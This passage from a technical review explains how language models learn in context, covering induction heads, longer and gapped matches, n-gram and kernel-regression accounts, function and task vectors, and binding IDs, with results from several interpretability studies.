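This fits what Olsson and colleagues had seen in their 13-billion-parameter model. One of its heads met the literal definition of an induction head on random tokens. When the same text appeared in English, French and German, that head also attended to the word that should come next in meaning. They guessed that induction heads in large models use the same mechanism on more abstract representations, but could not trace it. Luger and colleagues traced it for one head, on individual examples. They did not test whether removing the head makes the model's verse worse, and their feature analysis shows how the score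 arises but does not measure how much the prediction depends on it.

The rhyme example also gives little evidence about whether the copied content can be abstract, because a line break has no synonyms or translations. Feucht and colleagues provide better evidence. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that asked Llama-2-7b to translate a Spanish word into Italian, and put them into a prompt that asked it to translate a Japanese word into Chinese. The model then tended to give the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. The heads had moved the word's meaning, and other parts of the model determined the language.

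A feature at a position can also reflect the surrounding context. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) uses a prompt in which Maria would go to France or Spain for physics, or to Germany or France for math. The next sentence repeats the countries in the same order but leaves out physics and math. The researchers copied the hidden state of one "France" or the other from this second list into a prompt where "France" was ambiguous. The state from the first "France" made "physics" a more likely continuation, and the state from the last made "math" more likely. Both states belong to the same token, so the difference must come from context. According to Boguraev and colleagues, induction heads use this information to attend selectively to the copy of "France" that fits.

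The trace at a position doesn't have to come from the token just before it. In Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned before it, and had written features related to Zambia at the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is key composition, although the later head isn't an induction head.

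### Matches longer than one token

A match on a single token is often ambiguous. In "Dax is a baker. Wug is a pilot. Dax is a", both "baker" and "pilot" follow "a". But the last three tokens of the prompt, "Dax is a", match the text before "baker", while only the last two, "is a", match the text before "pilot".

For the induction head to use this difference, earlier heads must write traces of the last few tokens at both the candidate positions and the current one. If the induction head compares these traces offset by offset, the scores of the matching tokens add up. If each match adds 2 points, "baker" scores 6 and "pilot" scores 4. After the softmax, "baker" gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the attention weight of "pilot". Each additional matching token multiplies a position's attention weight relative to the other positions by this same factor.

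Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested whether Mistral-7B favours longer matches on ordinary prose. He ran 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels through the model and recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads. For a current position $x$ and an earlier position $p$, the match length $m$ is the number of consecutive tokens ending at $x$ that match those ending at $p-1$. The lift is the attention on $p$ divided by the head's average attention at about the same distance, so a lift of 1 means no preference.

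The table shows this lift for two strong heads and for all heads pooled, weighted by how much attention each head contributes. The "duplicate" column shows the lift for positions at the end of the earlier match instead of just after it.

| Match length | All heads | All heads, duplicate | Layer 18, head 0 | Layer 20, head 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 20.7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 176.3 | 52.3 |
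| 3 or more | 4.6 | 5.6 | 147.0 | 66.7 |

Comparing positions at similar distances controls for the general preference for nearby tokens. Oskin also left out "sinks", such as the first token and line breaks, where heads put attention when there is nothing to retrieve. Restricting the count to positions at least 65 tokens back changed no entry by more than one point. The result also holds across many heads. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for a one-token match, 101 had a lift that grew by a factor of at least 1.5 with match length.

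The values in the duplicate column are nearly the same as those for induction positions, so we can't tell from the pooled lift whether heads are completing a phrase or attending to the repeated phrase itself. The two values do differ for individual heads. For example, head 0 in layer 18 has a lift of 176.3 just after a two-token match but only 5.6 at the end of one, as expected of an induction head.

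Oskin connects these results with work on synthetic data, in which the weight that induction circuits gave a match grew exponentially with its length. The table is better evidence that longer matches get more attention than that the growth is exponential. The pooled lift more than doubles from one token to two, then rises by only about a fifth for three or more. Among 13 heads Oskin lists individually, five have a lower lift at three or more tokens than at two, and the largest increase is under 30%. This flattening doesn't prove that the heads stop comparing after two tokens, because attention weights cannot exceed 1 and several earlier copies of a common phrase may share the attention. The lift also doesn't control for the kind of word at each position. Oskin removed no heads, so the figures measure attention but not its effect on the output.

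### Whether the match can have gaps

A subsequence may skip tokens, but Oskin's match length counts only consecutive ones. If a match has a gap, the length includes only the tokens after the gap, so the table gives no evidence for or against matching with gaps.

In the original prompt, "Dax is a baker. Wug is a pilot. Dax works as a", the final "a" matches the "a" before "baker" and the "a" before "pilot". The word before "a" is "as" at the end of the prompt but "is" in the earlier sentences, so an induction head that requires consecutive matches will promote both jobs. If the head can skip tokens, "Dax … a" also matches before "baker". But "Dax" comes before "pilot" too, further back, so the head would have to allow short gaps and discount long ones, or use other information about which job belongs to whom.

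The mechanism permits gaps. The score adds up over offsets, so a mismatch at one offset loses only that token's points and the tokens beyond it still count. Oskin found traces of earlier tokens in Mistral-7B, where a key contains contributions from its own token and each of the four before it, with sizes of 4.9, 2.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. But comparing offset by offset works only if the gap is the same length in both places. "Dax" is two tokens before "a" in the first sentence and three in the last, so this simple version would not match the two occurrences.

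Some of Oskin's data hint that real heads do more than compare consecutive tokens. He selected 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current token and whose choice of occurrence best helped predict the model's next token. These heads chose the occurrence with the longest consecutive match only about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases where their choice led to a prediction, that prediction was right and the one from the longest match was wrong. In nearly 80% of those cases, the longest match did not extend beyond the current token.

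Oskin explains this by content, saying that the heads tend to attend to an occurrence in the same scene or about the same person. His two examples are "to pay the", completed from "to tell the coach", and "said the", completed from "said my convict to the sergeant". Both are also matches with gaps, "to … the" and "said … the". Two examples chosen for another purpose aren't enough to show which explanation is right. A direct test would be to change only the word before the gap, keeping the scene and the distance fixed, and check whether the attention moves.

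### Heads that do several things

Heads are labeled "induction heads" based on tests on repeated text, but a head that passes may do something quite different most of the time. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. Oskin sorted attention in Mistral-7B into twelve types by where it went and found that the median head's most common type accounted for only 23% of its attention, not counting sinks. Attention to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one was 1.7% of the total, or 3.4% when he included matches on a hidden state from the middle of the model.

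Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku 3.5 with three behaviours. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, it also attended from the second part of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret") and from the end of a year to its beginning ("776" to "1"). The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Even the description "attends within years" was too broad, since the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

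This objection weakens claims about what a head is for, but not the evidence that induction happens. The share of attention is a poor guide to importance, because copying the right name once can matter more than attending to the previous word many times. Oskin's 16 heads illustrate this on a small scale. A rule that copied from the occurrences they attended to raised agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points over a simple word-based predictor, compared with at most 0.96 for the best rule that chose the occurrence from the text alone. The name "induction head" also fits some heads much better than others. Head 0 in layer 18, for example, puts about half of its non-sink attention on positions that follow a match.

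Ablations are harder to interpret because removing a head removes everything it does. Feucht and colleagues found that removing token heads stops a model from copying nonsense but leaves translation and English copying intact. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the loss in these tests, but the results don't show what else the same heads contribute to ordinary text.

Behaviours that look unrelated may also be the same behaviour. Another head in Haiku 3.5 copies the label of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also worked on sentiment labels and on dialogue between two speakers. The features involved were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped those for relevant content close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that in all these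 cases the head copies whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. They do not yet have a description precise enough to test this on every example.

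## How the prompt's statistics and its task are inferred

An induction head that finds one match copies one token, but a longer prompt may contain several matches followed by different tokens. Suppose "Dax" occurs three times, twice before "baker" and once before "pilot". If the head divides its attention equally among the three following tokens, it copies "baker" with twice the weight of "pilot". These weights are proportional to how often each word has followed "Dax" so far, so the head in effect makes a small statistical estimate.

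### Counting over all earlier matches

An n-gram estimate predicts the next token from how often each token has followed the last $n-1$ tokens. A bigram estimate uses only the last one. Researchers usually study how transformers form such estimates on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on a fixed number of tokens before it. If each training sequence follows its own table of probabilities, the model has to work out the table from the sequence. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the output of an ideal induction head when the current token is $s_T$:

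$$\hat p(s') = \frac{\#\{i : s_{i-1}=s_T,\; s_i=s'\}}{\#\{i : s_{i-1}=s_T\}}$$

Suppose a two-state Markov chain has produced the sequence "A A B A B B A A B A". The current token is A, and the tokens after earlier A's were A, B, B, A and B, so the head gives B a probability of $3/5 = 0.6$. A model that only counted single tokens would give B a probability of $4/10 = 0.4$ and wrongly favor A. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains and found that the models form heads that compute accurate probabilities from bigram counts.

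Real attention never ignores the non-matching positions completely, and a head may compare more than one preceding token. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out the estimate that results. In their construction, $k$ heads in the first layer copy the last $k$ tokens to each position. A second-layer head then compares the copies offset by offset and adds $\beta_i$ to the score for a match at offset $i$. The probability of token $m$ is

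$$\hat p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}, \qquad \beta_M = \sum_{i\in M}\beta_i$$

Here $M$ is a set of matching offsets, $N_M$ is the number of earlier positions with exactly that set of matches, and $N_M(m)$ is how many of those have $m$ as their next token. The vocabulary size is $|V|$. The terms with $\kappa$ come from attention to a start token and vanish if there isn't one.

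For $k=1$ in the example, the five tokens after an A each get weight $e^{\beta_1}$, and the four after a B (A, B, A and A) each get weight 1. With $\beta_1 = 5$ the probability of B is 0.598, close to the 3/5 given by the exact count. With $\beta_1 = 2$ it is 0.566, and with $\beta_1 = 0$ the head averages all nine tokens equally and gives 0.444. The start token acts like extra observations. If it adds one imaginary A and one B to the exact count, the estimate becomes $4/7 \approx 0.57$, and a token that has never followed A still gets some probability.

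For $k=2$ the current context is "B A". With both $\beta$ values set to 2, the head weights the earlier positions like this:

| Which of the two tokens match | Next token A | Next token B | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 54.6 |
| only the nearer | 0 | 2 | 7.4 |
| only the farther | 1 | 0 | 7.4 |
| neither | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

The two exact matches are split evenly, so the shorter matches determine the result, and B gets 0.52. The third row is a match with a gap. A head of this kind therefore distinguishes $2^k$ patterns of agreement, one for each subsequence of the last $k$ tokens, provided the gaps have the same length in both places. But the weight of a pattern is always the product of its tokens' weights, so the head can't give a pair more weight than its two tokens imply.

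This construction outputs probabilities directly, whereas a standard transformer adds the head's output to the logits. If frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 are doubled to give logits of 1.2 and 0.8, the softmax returns almost exactly 0.6 and 0.4. But doubling frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05 gives probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14, so other parts of the model have to correct the scale. D'Angelo and colleagues still found the predicted behaviour in trained models, including fully standard ones. Without a start token, the models blended longer and shorter contexts. With one, they used extra counts, and they matched the best possible predictor when the probabilities after each context were independent of those after the others. When contexts with the same ending had related probabilities, the models combined both methods.

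The relevant context length can also vary within a chain. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a transformer construction that handles this case exactly and experiments in which models with two or more layers learned to do it.

The evidence is weaker for large language models. Oskin's measurements in Mistral-7B are consistent with an estimate that gives longer matches more weight, but they don't show that the output follows the counts.

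### Votes by similar examples

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ends with a new review. The new review repeats none of the others, so exact matching gives no answer. Kernel regression replaces the match with a degree of similarity $K$ and takes a weighted vote over the example labels $y_i$:

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(x, x_i)}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

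If the new review $x$ has similarities $K$ of 5, 1 and 2 to three reviews labelled positive, negative and positive, "positive" gets $7/8$ of the vote. The bigram count is the special case in which $K$ is 1 for an identical preceding token and 0 otherwise. An attention head has the same form, with the labels as values and the exponentiated score as $K$.

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a reason why a language model might do this. They assumed that training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one per task, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits tokens. The ideal predictor then weighs every task that could have produced the prompt, and they proved that its prediction approaches a kernel regression as the number of examples grows. However many examples there are, an error term remains that depends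 on how much the task's text differs from the training text as a whole. The theorem applies to the ideal predictor, and they describe the idea that a transformer computes this prediction with attention as a loose analogy.

To test the analogy, they averaged the examples' labels in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, weighting each label by a head's attention to that example. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, the averages from some heads in layers 16 to 21 matched the model's prediction up to 89.2% of the time and the true label up to 86.4% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time. This is a good fit, but it is the best result from a few hundred heads on a task with two possible answers, and it doesn't show that the model depends on those heads.

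Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, went further by cutting connections. Their account of classification in Llama 3 and Falcon models is an induction circuit over whole examples. The model encodes each text at the token just before its label, usually a colon, then copies this encoding to the label. The final colon attends to labels that carry an encoding similar to its own and copies them. Cutting each connection in all layers of Llama 3 8B, with four examples in the prompt, changed the average accuracy on six datasets as follows:

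| Connection cut | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Example text to its colon | −30.6 |
| New text to the final colon | −28.4 |
| Example colon to its label | −3.4 |
| Example label to the final colon | −10.2 |
| No examples in the prompt at all | −17.9 |

The intact model scored 68.6%, and cutting equally many random connections lowered the score by at most 1.6 points. So copying from labels to the final colon accounts for a bit more than half of what the examples add, and the rest must come through other routes. Cutting the connections between each example's colon and its label has only a small effect, which is hard to reconcile with this account, because without that trace the final colon has nothing to compare. The loss may be small because labels can still attend to the example text directly. Cutting the connections between the example text and its colon makes the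 model score lower than it does with no examples, so that cut must do more than remove the information in the examples.

Cho and colleagues also found that most heads that attend to labels do not favor the correct ones. The useful similarity appears only in the low-dimensional spaces that a minority of heads use for comparison.

Han and colleagues acknowledge two problems with kernel regression. A weighted vote is the same whatever order the examples come in, but real models are sensitive to order. Models also often stay accurate when many of the labels are wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest that later examples get more attention because hidden states at nearby positions are more similar, and that wrong labels do less harm because a label and the text it contradicts partly cancel in the hidden state. They treat the order effect as an objection to kernel regression, but it seems to count only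 against a kernel that depends on content alone. If $K$ also depends on position, the vote will favour later examples.

It is less clear how much the examples contribute to the classification itself. For Llama 3 70B, Cho and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on hidden states from 256 labelled inputs. It reached 84.3% accuracy using layer 34 of 80, while the model's own output was right 66.2% of the time. The hidden state therefore contained more information about the right answer than the model's output reflected. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in seven Llama and Gemma models in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. They measured how well a straight boundary could separate the hidden states of texts with different labels, and how closely the direction of that separation aligned with the unembedding vectors of the label words. Adding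 examples to the prompt improved the separation only a little but improved the alignment a lot. In their experiments, previous-token heads drove the separation and induction heads drove the alignment. For familiar tasks like sentiment classification, then, the model may use the examples mostly to determine which words to answer with.

### One step of gradient descent inside attention

Another account treats the examples as training data for a small model inside the transformer. Suppose the examples are pairs of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$ related by an unknown matrix, $y = Wx$. Start from $W = 0$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i \lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$. The new matrix and its prediction for a new $x$ are

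$$W_1 = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad W_1 x = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, so the raw scores serve as the attention weights. If the keys are the $x_i$, the query is $x$ and the values are $\eta y_i$, its output equals the sum on the right. The transformer's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Suppose the examples are pairs of single numbers instead of vectors, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, so the true rule is to double the input. A step size of 0.2 gives $W_1 = 0.2\,(2 + 8) = 2$, which correctly predicts 6 for $x = 3$. With a step size of 0.1, $W_1$ is only 1 and the prediction is 3, so the model would need more steps, for instance in further layers.

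Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers learn from examples in the prompt by carrying out steps of gradient descent. *Counting Hypothesis* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) summarises the work that followed. Transformers trained on suitable regression tasks can carry out such steps. For pretrained language models, Dai and colleagues reported that attention heads behave similarly when a model sees examples in the prompt and when it trains on them. Deutch and colleagues later questioned that evidence, and the matter remains open. Han and colleagues object that the theoretical constructions assume linear rules and single-token inputs, whereas language models have to compare whole texts.

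Cho and colleagues add that gradient-based learning, unlike in-context learning, is fragile when labels are wrong. This objection seems too strong for the one-step version, where each example adds one term to a sum, so a few wrong labels shift the result only in proportion. The order of examples is a bigger difficulty, because the sum ignores it, as simple kernel regression does.

### Vectors that stand for a task

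The correct answer to the prompt "Paris: France, London: UK, Washington DC:", an example from Lee and Vijayan, is "US", which does not appear in the prompt. A vote over the labels "France" and "UK" therefore cannot produce it. The model has to infer the relation from the examples and get the country from a stored association.

In 2023 Hendel and colleagues, and independently Todd and colleagues in work published in 2024, found vectors inside language models that carry such a relation. Hendel and colleagues used hidden states from a middle layer, which they called task vectors, while Todd and colleagues built "function vectors" from the outputs of selected attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, follow the second recipe. For a task $t$, they average the output $a(p)$ of each head over a set $P_t$ of prompts that demonstrate the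 task, then add up the averages over a set $\mathcal A$ of heads:

$$\bar a^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a(p), \qquad v_t = \sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}$$

The heads are chosen by testing each one on prompts whose answers have been shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The test replaces the head's output with its average $\bar a^{\,t}$ and measures how much the model's score for the correct answer rises. The increase, averaged over tasks, is the head's function-vector score, and $\mathcal A$ contains the 2% of heads with the highest scores.

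Yin and Steinhardt added $v_t$ to the hidden states a third of the way through the model. Averaged over 40 tasks, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most of the twelve models they tested, with Pythia-2.8B the exception. So a single vector can carry the relation. This test is easier than one without examples, because the shuffled prompts still show what kind of answer to give, such as the name of a country. But Todd and colleagues had also recovered the behaviour without any examples.

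Neither result explains how a model builds the vector. The counting hypothesis of Lee and Vijayan is an attempt to do so, and it makes three assumptions. First, feed-forward layers write several possible continuations into the residual stream at once, so that after "Paris" the hidden state contains both "France" and "fashion":

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j$$

where each $c_j$ stands for a possible answer. Continuations of different kinds, geographical or artistic for instance, also lie in different subspaces. Finally, the last token attends about equally to every example. The geographical subspace then appears in both examples, the others don't, and the final colon favours the geographical continuation of "Washington DC".

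The arithmetic behind this is averaging. If $n$ examples share one component of strength 1, and each also has an unrelated component of strength 1 in a random direction, the average keeps the shared component at 1 and shrinks the unrelated part to about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.45 for five examples and 0.32 for ten. Averaging over many prompts, as in the recipe for function vectors, shrinks the unrelated part further.

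Lee and Vijayan decomposed the hidden states at the colons and at the answers in six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters, using six tasks such as antonyms and capitals. They usually found similar components at both positions. The hidden state at the last colon also aligned with the components of the answers, more closely in deeper layers. In three of the models, they compared the relative strengths of the leading components between right and wrong answers. The relative strengths differed significantly in 11 of 18 combinations of model and task, but in none of the three models for translating English into French.

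This evidence is still weak. A colon that predicts an answer should share components with that answer whether or not the model counts anything, so a useful control would be prompts whose examples follow no common rule. The results are also correlational. The assumption of equal attention conflicts with the finding that some heads pick out similar examples, although Lee and Vijayan think unequal attention would only make the count less accurate.

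### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Copying (induction) heads and function-vector heads both respond to examples, so either could explain few-shot performance, which is accuracy on a new input after a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two in twelve models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave heads an induction score, based on attention on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, then took the top 2% on each. In seven models the two sets shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

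This correlation matters for ablations. When they replaced the outputs of 1–20% of heads with their averages, removing induction heads did reduce few-shot accuracy by more than removing random heads, though by less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% of the other kind:

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters |
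|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | falls about as much as with random heads |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | falls substantially |

The accuracies were averages over 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, and none of these tasks had been used to score the heads. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally. The ranking was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with scale.

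The comparison favours function-vector heads to some extent. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads by their causal effect on few-shot answers and then measured few-shot accuracy, but chose induction heads by their attention patterns on random text. Many of the tasks, like the one with capitals, also have no answer in the prompt to copy. Yang and colleagues used classification tasks whose labels do appear in the prompt, which may be why they give induction heads a large role and even describe the heads' outputs as working like task vectors. The results are consistent if induction heads supply answers that are in the prompt, and function-vector heads supply the relation when the answer is not there.

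Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, but no head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps function-vector heads develop, but they did not test whether function-vector heads still form when induction heads can't.

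### When a model counts and when it recognises

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, produced both kinds of mechanism in one small model and could control which one appeared. They drew $K$ Markov chains over ten states, fixed them, and trained a two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers on sequences from these chains. The model can predict the next state in four ways:

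| | From how often each state occurs | From pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the sequence | predict the common states | count what followed the current state |
| Recognise one of the $K$ chains | identify the chain, use its stored table | identify the chain, use its stored table |

Recognizing which known chain produced a prompt takes less evidence than estimating its transitions by counting. Suppose there are only two chains over A and B, equally common, and the current state repeats with probability 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other. After "B B B B A", bigram counts give no estimate of what follows A, because A has not occurred before. But three repeats and one switch have probability $0.9^3\times 0.1 = 0.0729$ under the first chain and $0.2^3\times 0.8 = 0.0064$ under the second. The first chain is therefore 92% likely, and the probability that A repeats is about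 0.84. However, a model that has stored only these two transition tables will make wrong predictions on a third chain.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the vector on one connection at a time with its average and measuring the change in the output. Counting pairs used the induction circuit. Recognition from pairs used a different one. Its first layer combines each state with the previous one into a pair embedding $\lambda$, the second attention layer averages these over the whole sequence, and the last feed-forward layer $\psi$ combines the average with the current state:

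$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat p = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector. $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear, because if it represented a pair of states as a vector for one plus a vector for the other, the average would contain only the frequencies of single states, not of pairs.

The patching test supports this reading. Gibson and colleagues ran the model on a sequence from chain A but replaced the second attention layer's output with its output on a sequence from chain B. The model then predicted with chain B's probabilities. Linear decoders also suggested that $\varphi_n$ holds the probability that each stored chain produced the sequence, rather than the transition counts.

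The model's final circuit depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the model memorised them. Between about 94 and 7,000, it first formed the induction circuit and later switched to memorising. Above about 7,000, it should keep using the induction circuit indefinitely, though that threshold is extrapolated from training times, and another measure gave a figure nearer 5,000.

The lower threshold seems to depend on whether the induction circuit forms before the model memorises the chains. With $K = 94$, runs that differed only in their random starting point either formed the circuit early or never did. Slowing only the growth of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold, with the architecture unchanged. Giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the current chain, which makes memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. The upper threshold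 looks like a limit on capacity, mainly on how many tables the last feed-forward layer can retrieve from the task vector.

A task vector can generalise rather than memorise the training chains. In a simplified model without an induction circuit, the task vector $\varphi_n$ supported accurate predictions for new chains if the training chains were diverse and the vector had about as many dimensions as the table has entries, here $10^2 = 100$. Gibson and colleagues suggest that large models may likewise gather evidence in early layers, pool it and decode it later. Their evidence comes from a two-layer model and ten-state chains, so how data diversity affects language models remains an open question.

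### Links between tokens and summaries of the prompt

N-gram counting and kernel regression link particular tokens, so the model keeps each earlier item at its own position and weights it only when the query arrives. Task vectors, function vectors and the counting hypothesis instead describe a summary in which the examples no longer remain separate, or at least don't have to.

Gradient descent by linear attention can be read either as a weighted sum of the individual examples' labels or as one matrix, summarising all the examples, applied to the query $x$, because $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$ equals $\big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\big)\,x$. Softmax removes this equivalence, since its weights depend on the query in a way that no fixed matrix of this size reproduces in general.

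For the prompt about Dax and Wug, a summary containing only the fact that people have jobs makes both "baker" and "pilot" likely. To choose between them, the model must keep Dax's job separate from Wug's.

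## How attributes are bound to the right entity

To complete "Dax is a baker. Wug is a pilot. Dax works as a" correctly, the model needs information about which job goes with which name, not just which names and jobs are present. This is called the binding problem. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to how people recognise which object a feature, such as a colour, belongs to.

Induction heads can solve the problem when the end of the prompt repeats earlier wording closely enough. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding without that help. Its prompts contain "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and a similar sentence about Bob and Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. The answer, "Bangkok", isn't in the prompt, so the model has to link "Bob" to "Thailand" in context and then get the capital from a stored association.

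### A mark shared by both words

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair a mark, which they call a binding ID, and attaches it to both words. For a name $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair number $k$, the hidden states are

$$h_{\text{name}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_{\text{attribute}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ vectors depend only on the word, and the $b$ vectors depend only on the pair's number. The two versions of a mark, $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, can differ as long as the model can match them. When a question mentions a name, the model looks up the attribute whose mark matches the name's.

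Suppose the hidden states at the job words have four coordinates, two for the word and two for the mark that ties it to a person, with "baker" at $(1,0,1,0)$ and "pilot" at $(0,1,0,1)$. A question about Dax produces the query $(0,0,1,0)$, which has a dot product of 1 with "baker" and 0 with "pilot". Adding $(0,0,-1,1)$ to "baker" and subtracting it from "pilot" changes the states to $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. The word coordinates stay the same, but the question about Dax now retrieves "pilot".

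Feng and Steinhardt carried out this swap in LLaMA-30b:

1. They sampled 500 prompts with two pairs and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the second country and those at the first. The countries varied from prompt to prompt, so their content should cancel and leave $\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$. They computed $\Delta_E$ for names in the same way.
2. In a new prompt, they added $\Delta_A$ to the states at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second.
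3. They held the other hidden states in the two sentences fixed, so that the change could affect the answer only through the countries.
4. They asked about each person and counted how often the model chose the city that was right for the unaltered prompt, after correcting for a general preference for later answers.

| Change | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
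| Swap the countries' marks | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' marks | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Guessing between the two cities would give an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy near zero means the model almost always named the other person's city. Swapping both sets of marks restores the match, as the formula predicts.

The mark isn't simply the word's position in the text. The LLaMA models apply position information inside each attention layer, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a word's apparent position without changing its hidden state. Moving the two names past each other in this way barely changed the answers. The marks also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, marks taken from sentences about people's favourite foods gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% with the task's own marks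 and about 30% with no marks.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, later found similar marks in small models trained from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should continue with "tall". Swapping the mark at the final token switched the answer every time. The rate fell to 44% when each training token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. A network without attention also reached 100%. But every sequence had the same five-token layout, so the second pair always began at the third position, and the experiment can't distinguish a mark for the pair from a mark for its position.

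In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the marks that bind attributes to entities seem to have two parts, one for the entity and one for the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that gave each person several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. When projected onto two dimensions, the hidden states at the attributes formed a grid, with one axis for the order of the people and the other for the order of the relations. Shifting a query's states one step along either axis raised the logit of the answer in the neighbouring cell and lowered that of the original answer. Disturbing the attributes' states within the plane of the grid lowered accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

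### Retrieval by position, name or pointer

With only two pairs, each pair is either the first or the last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that a mark for the pair's number was no longer enough. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism looks for the pair with a certain number, for example the second. It corresponds to the shared mark.
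- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question and looks for the attribute that came with that name.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

The model needs the pointer when the answer comes earlier in the context than the word the question repeats, as when "Dax" comes before "baker" and the question is "Who is a baker?". Attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "Dax" can't contain information about "baker" for the question to match. But the state at "baker" can store a pointer to "Dax". When "baker" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it to "Dax".

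In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and copied the hidden state at the last token of one into the other. The first prompt said that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asked about Tim. The second said that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asked about Ann. They copied the state from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's response then depends on what the copied state contains:

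| Information used from the copied state | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "The second pair" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| None | tea |

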